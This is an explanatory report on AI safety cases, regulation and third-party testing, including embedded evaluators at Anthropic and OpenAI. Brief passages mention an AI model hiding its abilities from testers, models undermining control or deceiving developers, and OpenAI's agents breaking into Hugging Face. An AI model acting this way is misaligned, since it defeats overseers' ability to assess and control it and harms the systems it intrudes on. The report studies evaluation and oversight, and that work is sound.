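In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had already produced a safety case for the Nimrod, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

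The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. It missed the main dangers because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was "safe anyway". This is an example of confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. A company creates similar pressure when, shortly before a planned launch, it asks its staff to show that a product is safe.

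Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, considers confirmation bias one of their central problems, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a different problem, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

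However, the Nimrod inquiry does not support abandoning safety cases. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). The inquiry is strong evidence that a bad safety case can give false reassurance, but it cannot show how often that happens because it studied only one accident.

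Supporters of safety cases reply that developers should build disagreement into the process. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the approach Bloomfield and Rushby use, calls for actively searching for defeaters, recording the answers to them, and building counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside reviewers whose explicit job is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. The Nimrod case shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough. Reviewers also need access to the evidence, enough time, and the authority to delay deployment until the developer has answered their objections.

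### Whether the cases improve decisions

Even some supporters of safety cases accept that there is little evidence about their value. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence poor. The main investigation they found relied on published literature and interviews, and many other reports were little more than detailed anecdotes. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) likewise describes the effect of safety cases on safety as inconclusive.

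A direct experiment on whether safety cases improve safety would be expensive. Researchers would need similar systems developed with and without a safety case, and would then have to wait for accidents that may be very rare. Habli and colleagues point out that few companies would pay to do the work twice. They also note that most other safety activities lack such evidence too, so the useful question is whether a safety case is better than spending the money on something else, such as more testing or stricter technical rules.

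The 25 problems reported to Diemert and colleagues are encouraging, but they come from one participant's recollection. The researchers also recruited people from their own professional networks, who may be unusually favourable to the method. In a smaller experiment, researchers could plant known errors in a set of assurance cases, give some reviewers the cases with a list of defeaters and others the cases alone, and compare how many errors each group found. This would test whether the format helps reviewers, but not whether it prevents accidents.

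### Aviation

Regulators differ on whether they require an assurance case. Diemert and colleagues list cars, railways, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas among the industries whose standards or regulations require one. Aviation relies more on prescribed development processes, in which engineers have to trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves. They cannot do this for a neural network.

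The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" to fill this gap. Its 2024 guidance asks developers to:

- define the operating conditions and show that the data cover them;
- document how they trained the model;
- estimate how well the model will perform on cases it has not seen;
- verify the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer.

In November 2025 EASA published a proposal to turn its guidance on trustworthy AI into formal specifications.

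The 2024 guidance covers systems that assist a person or work with one, and models that learn from labelled or unlabelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and models that continue to learn in service. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been working on a joint standard known as ARP6983 and ED-324. The standard was still a draft when EASA published its proposal, and it covered only models trained on labelled examples before they enter service. Both documents could cover a network that recognises runways in camera images, but neither would cover a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning.

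The unresolved problem is how to use this evidence to show that a system meets the required failure rate. Good data and careful training can support a claim about average accuracy, but they do not show that a dangerous failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing cannot demonstrate a rate that low either.

### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends existing car safety standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full international standard. To follow it, manufacturers must derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage the data throughout its life, test the component and argue that it is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product and lists the topics it must address. Practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that they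 use UL 4600 as a checklist. The standard sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate, so two companies could follow it and accept very different levels of risk.

UN vehicle regulations are legally binding in the many countries that apply them, but the United States is not one of them. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Authorities examine the manufacturer's safety documents and processes, and test the car on a track and on the road. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, the car must avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver could avoid.

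A broader UN regulation covers automated driving in general. The draft approved by the responsible working party in January 2026 requires a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and reports from use. This combination is better than any single test because reports from use can expose errors in the original safety case. But the standard of "a competent and careful human driver" sets no numerical threshold, and a few track tests cannot show how often a detector will miss someone. The manufacturer and the authority still have to agree on how much evidence is enough.

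### Medicine

Most AI medical devices reach the US market by a route that requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer may be able to show this with tests on stored images alone.

Updates are a particular problem because a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a significant change. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance, based on a predetermined change control plan that the manufacturer submits. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The method must include the pass marks the updated device has to meet.

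For example, the maker of a detector for diabetic eye disease might want to support a new camera. Its plan could require the retrained model to reach at least 90% sensitivity on 500 diseased eyes photographed with that camera. The company could release the model without another application, but only if it passed this and the other tests in the plan.

This is a sensible way to handle retraining, but a plan like this could still allow a harmful update. The new model might reach 90% while missing patients the old one caught, unless the plan also limits such misses. A hospital should therefore ask to see the results for each update.

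### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to many industries, although cars and aircraft remain mainly under their own laws. Its main testing duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, or serve as safety components in certain regulated products.

Providers of these systems must test them against measures and thresholds set in advance. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, including protection, where appropriate, against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

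The Act does not define "appropriate" with a number. A provider of a tool that screens job applicants could report 85% accuracy, and a buyer could not determine from the Act alone whether that was enough. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body.

Harmonised standards are supposed to make these duties more specific. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only after the European Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted faster procedures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

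Because of the delay, the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Buyers can already ask suppliers which measures, thresholds and test data they plan to use for Article 15, and write the answers into the contract.

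## Who tests the systems, and how good the testing is

Clients usually hire a tester because they cannot do the work themselves, so they also struggle to judge whether it was done well. A hospital may not notice that the robustness score in a report is based on weak attacks. Specialists make mistakes too. For example, the Singapore report's estimate of how many prompts it takes to catch a rare failure was about nine times too low.

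### The market and its tools

The UK government valued the British AI assurance market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and estimated that it employed 12,500 people. It counted 524 companies operating in that market, but only 161 UK-based assurance firms. It also described third-party testers as a relatively small part of the market, so a client looking for an outside tester has far fewer than 524 companies to choose from. The government projects that the market will reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to wider use of AI are removed, which would require growth of about 30% a year.

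The government identifies four problems for third-party testers:

- **Quality:** buyers cannot tell how good a service is. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues them.
- **Skills:** testers may need to know machine learning, law and technical standards. Firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and not very practical.
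- **Access:** clients hold back information about their systems.
- **Innovation:** testing methods have to keep up with new AI systems, but investors have little incentive to fund them.

As evidence of poor quality, the government says that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The figure comes from *Risky Analysis*, a 2023 report by the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit. The forum reviewed 18 tools, so 38% means about seven. It counted any tool that mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three methods it considered faulty. Two of these, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, and can give misleading explanations. The third, the four-fifths rule from American employment law, treats a selection process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. The forum objected to its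 use outside that setting.

The 18 tools in the World Privacy Forum's review were mainly frameworks, guides and software from governments and international bodies, so the 38% is not a failure rate for commercial testing products. A guide could count towards it just by recommending one of the methods. Neither the review nor the government's figures measured the share of known faults that a testing firm finds, which would be more useful to a buyer.

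### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists an employer in deciding whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use such software to have an independent auditor calculate its impact ratios by sex and race every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. Only 18 employers, about 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Each employer decides whether its software influences hiring enough for the law to apply, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such software, has decided that the law does not cover its software, or is breaking the law.

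Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. The high ratios may be due more to which employers publish than to the hiring software itself. The law does not ban tools with poor ratios, but publishing a poor ratio could invite a lawsuit, so an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

Official enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city's helpline also misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

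The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the city wrote the law too narrowly to change employers' behaviour much. The Comptroller's findings suggest that a broader law would also have needed better enforcement. Employers can easily avoid an audit requirement if they decide whether it covers them and nobody checks.

### What each level of access lets a tester find

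*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access that a client can give a tester.

| Access | What the tester can use | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | Inputs and outputs only | Common errors, and failures that a skilled questioner can provoke |
| Grey box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the model came to a different answer |
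| White box | The model's parameters and internal activity, and the ability to retrain a copy | Worst-case inputs, hidden abilities and some causes of errors |
| Outside the box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Leakage, gaps in the data and problems the developer already knows about |

The image attacks described earlier take many more queries without the model's parameters. The simplest way to estimate the gradient for a CIFAR-10 picture is then to change each of the 3,072 colour values slightly and measure how the output changes. This takes 3,073 queries for one step and about 123,000 for a 40-step attack. Other methods need fewer queries but estimate the gradient less accurately.

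Retraining helps testers tell whether a model lacks an ability or has learned not to show it. If a chatbot refuses every request for help with a cyberattack, a tester who can only ask it questions will see only refusals. A tester who can retrain a copy on a few examples may find that the model is able to help. This matters if users can also retrain the model or an attacker might steal it.

Even with white-box access, a tester who has the parameters but not the training data will struggle to establish whether the test questions were in that data. Conversations with staff can also help. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

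Developers object that wider access could expose trade secrets or let somebody steal the model. Casper and colleagues reply that testers can work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that runs their calculations without giving them the model's parameters. According to the UK government, its AI Security Institute has tried secure environments for such tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

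Some engagements need less access than this. A tester checking an airline's search assistant for wrong answers can do most of the testing with queries, the airline's documents and a record of what the system retrieved. Testers need much more access to support a claim that a model has no dangerous abilities or would not deceive its developers.

### Testers inside the AI companies

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. NPR reports that the promise followed disclosures that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

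Anthropic was the first of the two companies to announce such an arrangement. On 15 October it said it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees work with company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic likens them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But METR depends on Anthropic's agreement, while bank examiners have legal powers.

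On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Apollo and Transluce are the clearest. They come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

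| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine control, and whether safeguards would detect it | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff, for four months | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks |
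| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Limits on publication | No veto, and METR may say whether redactions were justified | Staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

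METR's access has already produced findings that an outsider could not have reached. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, described a factor above two as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

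However, readers cannot check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, a much broader range than the categories it announced in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

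The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the redacted material because it could help other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having only Anthropic's because METR was free to disagree with the company publicly and did so.

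OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism. Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee not approved by OpenAI contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

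In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, but they know about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Clients' contracts with testers often lack such a clause, so a reader of the report may never learn what the client refused to show the testers.

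### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It commits each company to four layers of checks, as Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
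2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

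In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the external assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may do this work could bring the company business.

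The objection is still sound, and the two embedded programmes illustrate it. OpenAI says its programme fulfils the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, although he thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's earlier promise. Anthropic's much broader terms for METR could meet the same commitment. Desai's commercial interest matters more in judging her remedies. Minimum qualifications and accreditation would favour established assessment firms over small research groups, which may be better at finding unfamiliar failures. She argues that assessments need both kinds of expertise, and warns against making them too expensive for smaller developers.

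### Who chooses the tester and who pays

The usual conflict of interest is that the client chooses the tester and pays the bill. A tester known for harsh reports may lose business to a more lenient one. Even honest testers can produce a misleading result if the client can choose between their reports. Suppose five firms would each miss a serious fault 20% of the time, independently of one another. A client that hires all five and publishes only the best report has a

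1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

chance of getting at least one report that misses the fault. Buyers should therefore ask a supplier how many assessments it commissioned.

An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, suggests how strong these incentives can be. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 factories that normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

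Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Chimney measurements are also easier to repeat than assessments of AI models. But a regulator or a group of buyers could try the same arrangement with AI testers.

A tester that refuses payment can still depend on the developer in other ways. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI approves its staff, pays for the computing and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce also hopes to do a more complete assessment in 2027, and could lose that chance if the relationship broke down. It has some protection, because it can report refused requests publicly and take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's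 board.

Testers may also have helped build what they assess. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and later reports on whether they work. This can be hard to avoid, since clients want advice on repairs and the firm that found a fault is well placed to give it. A client can use one firm for the repairs and another for the final test, but this costs more.

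A testing firm's ownership can also create a conflict of interest. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tested AI models for weaknesses, in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought a similar firm, Protect AI, in 2025. Both buyers sell security products, so they may gain from finding problems that those products address. A purchase by an AI developer would be more serious, because the tester could then be assessing its owner's models or those of its owner's rivals. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. He adds that Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, since the main readers of its work will be OpenAI's researchers.

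### Accreditation and certification

Singapore is setting up a scheme to accredit firms that test generative AI applications, which could help buyers who cannot judge testers for themselves. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* was due to open in the third quarter of 2026. It charges no fees, and accreditation lasts 12 months. Assessors compare a firm's testing services with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit, and examine its track record, finances, capacity and business scope.

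The foundation says that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. The tests cover a defined set of risks at one point in time, so they exclude new risks, differences in how a client deploys the system, problems in connecting it to other companies' systems, and later updates. These are large exclusions, because many of the failures described earlier arose from updates or from differences between the test and real use.

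The published criteria also do not include independence from the client. The foundation wants the trade to grow and may introduce accredited firms to customers, which could make it reluctant to reject many applicants.

Competence could be checked directly by giving every applicant the same AI application with known faults planted in it. Medical laboratories take tests like this, analysing samples whose contents the organiser already knows. If a firm found 16 of 20 planted faults, its detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. A test of that size could identify a very poor tester but could not rank several good ones. The faults would also have to be new each time. Buyers would still learn something about a firm's competence that they cannot learn from a review of its documents and track record.

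AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is an American start-up that also works on insurance for agents. Certification includes technical tests every quarter, which is better than a single test before release. But if a company updates its agent every week, quarterly tests cover only about one version in 13.

A more basic weakness is that AIUC also accredits the auditors who certify agents against its standard. If the auditors are too lenient, AIUC would have to discipline them, even though it benefits from having more certified agents. Insurance could counter this incentive, since insurers lose money when a certified agent causes damage. This protection depends on who pays the claims and whether the policy covers the failures that matter to the buyer. Accreditation by a body with no stake in the standard would be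 more convincing.

The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, has joined with AIUC to offer the AIUC-1 certificate together with a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants report on a company's controls over matters such as data security. Desai calls this a promising step. The combination makes sense because accountants have long-established rules on independence and quality review, while the AIUC-1 tests examine how the agent behaves. A buyer still needs to read both reports, because a company can protect its customers' data very well and still sell an agent that makes errors such as sending refunds to the wrong people.

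The British government decided in 2025 that it was too early to rely on accrediting firms or certifying their methods. Few suitable standards existed, and certifying a method could suggest that experts agreed on it when they did not. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for cybersecurity products, it took an average of six months to a year, by which time an AI supplier might have replaced the model.

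The government chose instead to make AI testing a profession. In its first year, a group of professional and standards bodies was to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills testers need and list the information they need from clients. Individual testers would be certified or registered later, possibly starting with auditors. The government also set aside £11 million for new testing methods. The list could help testers insist on better access, and qualifications could help buyers avoid incompetent testers. But even qualified testers would still depend on their clients for future contracts, which a voluntary code does little to change.
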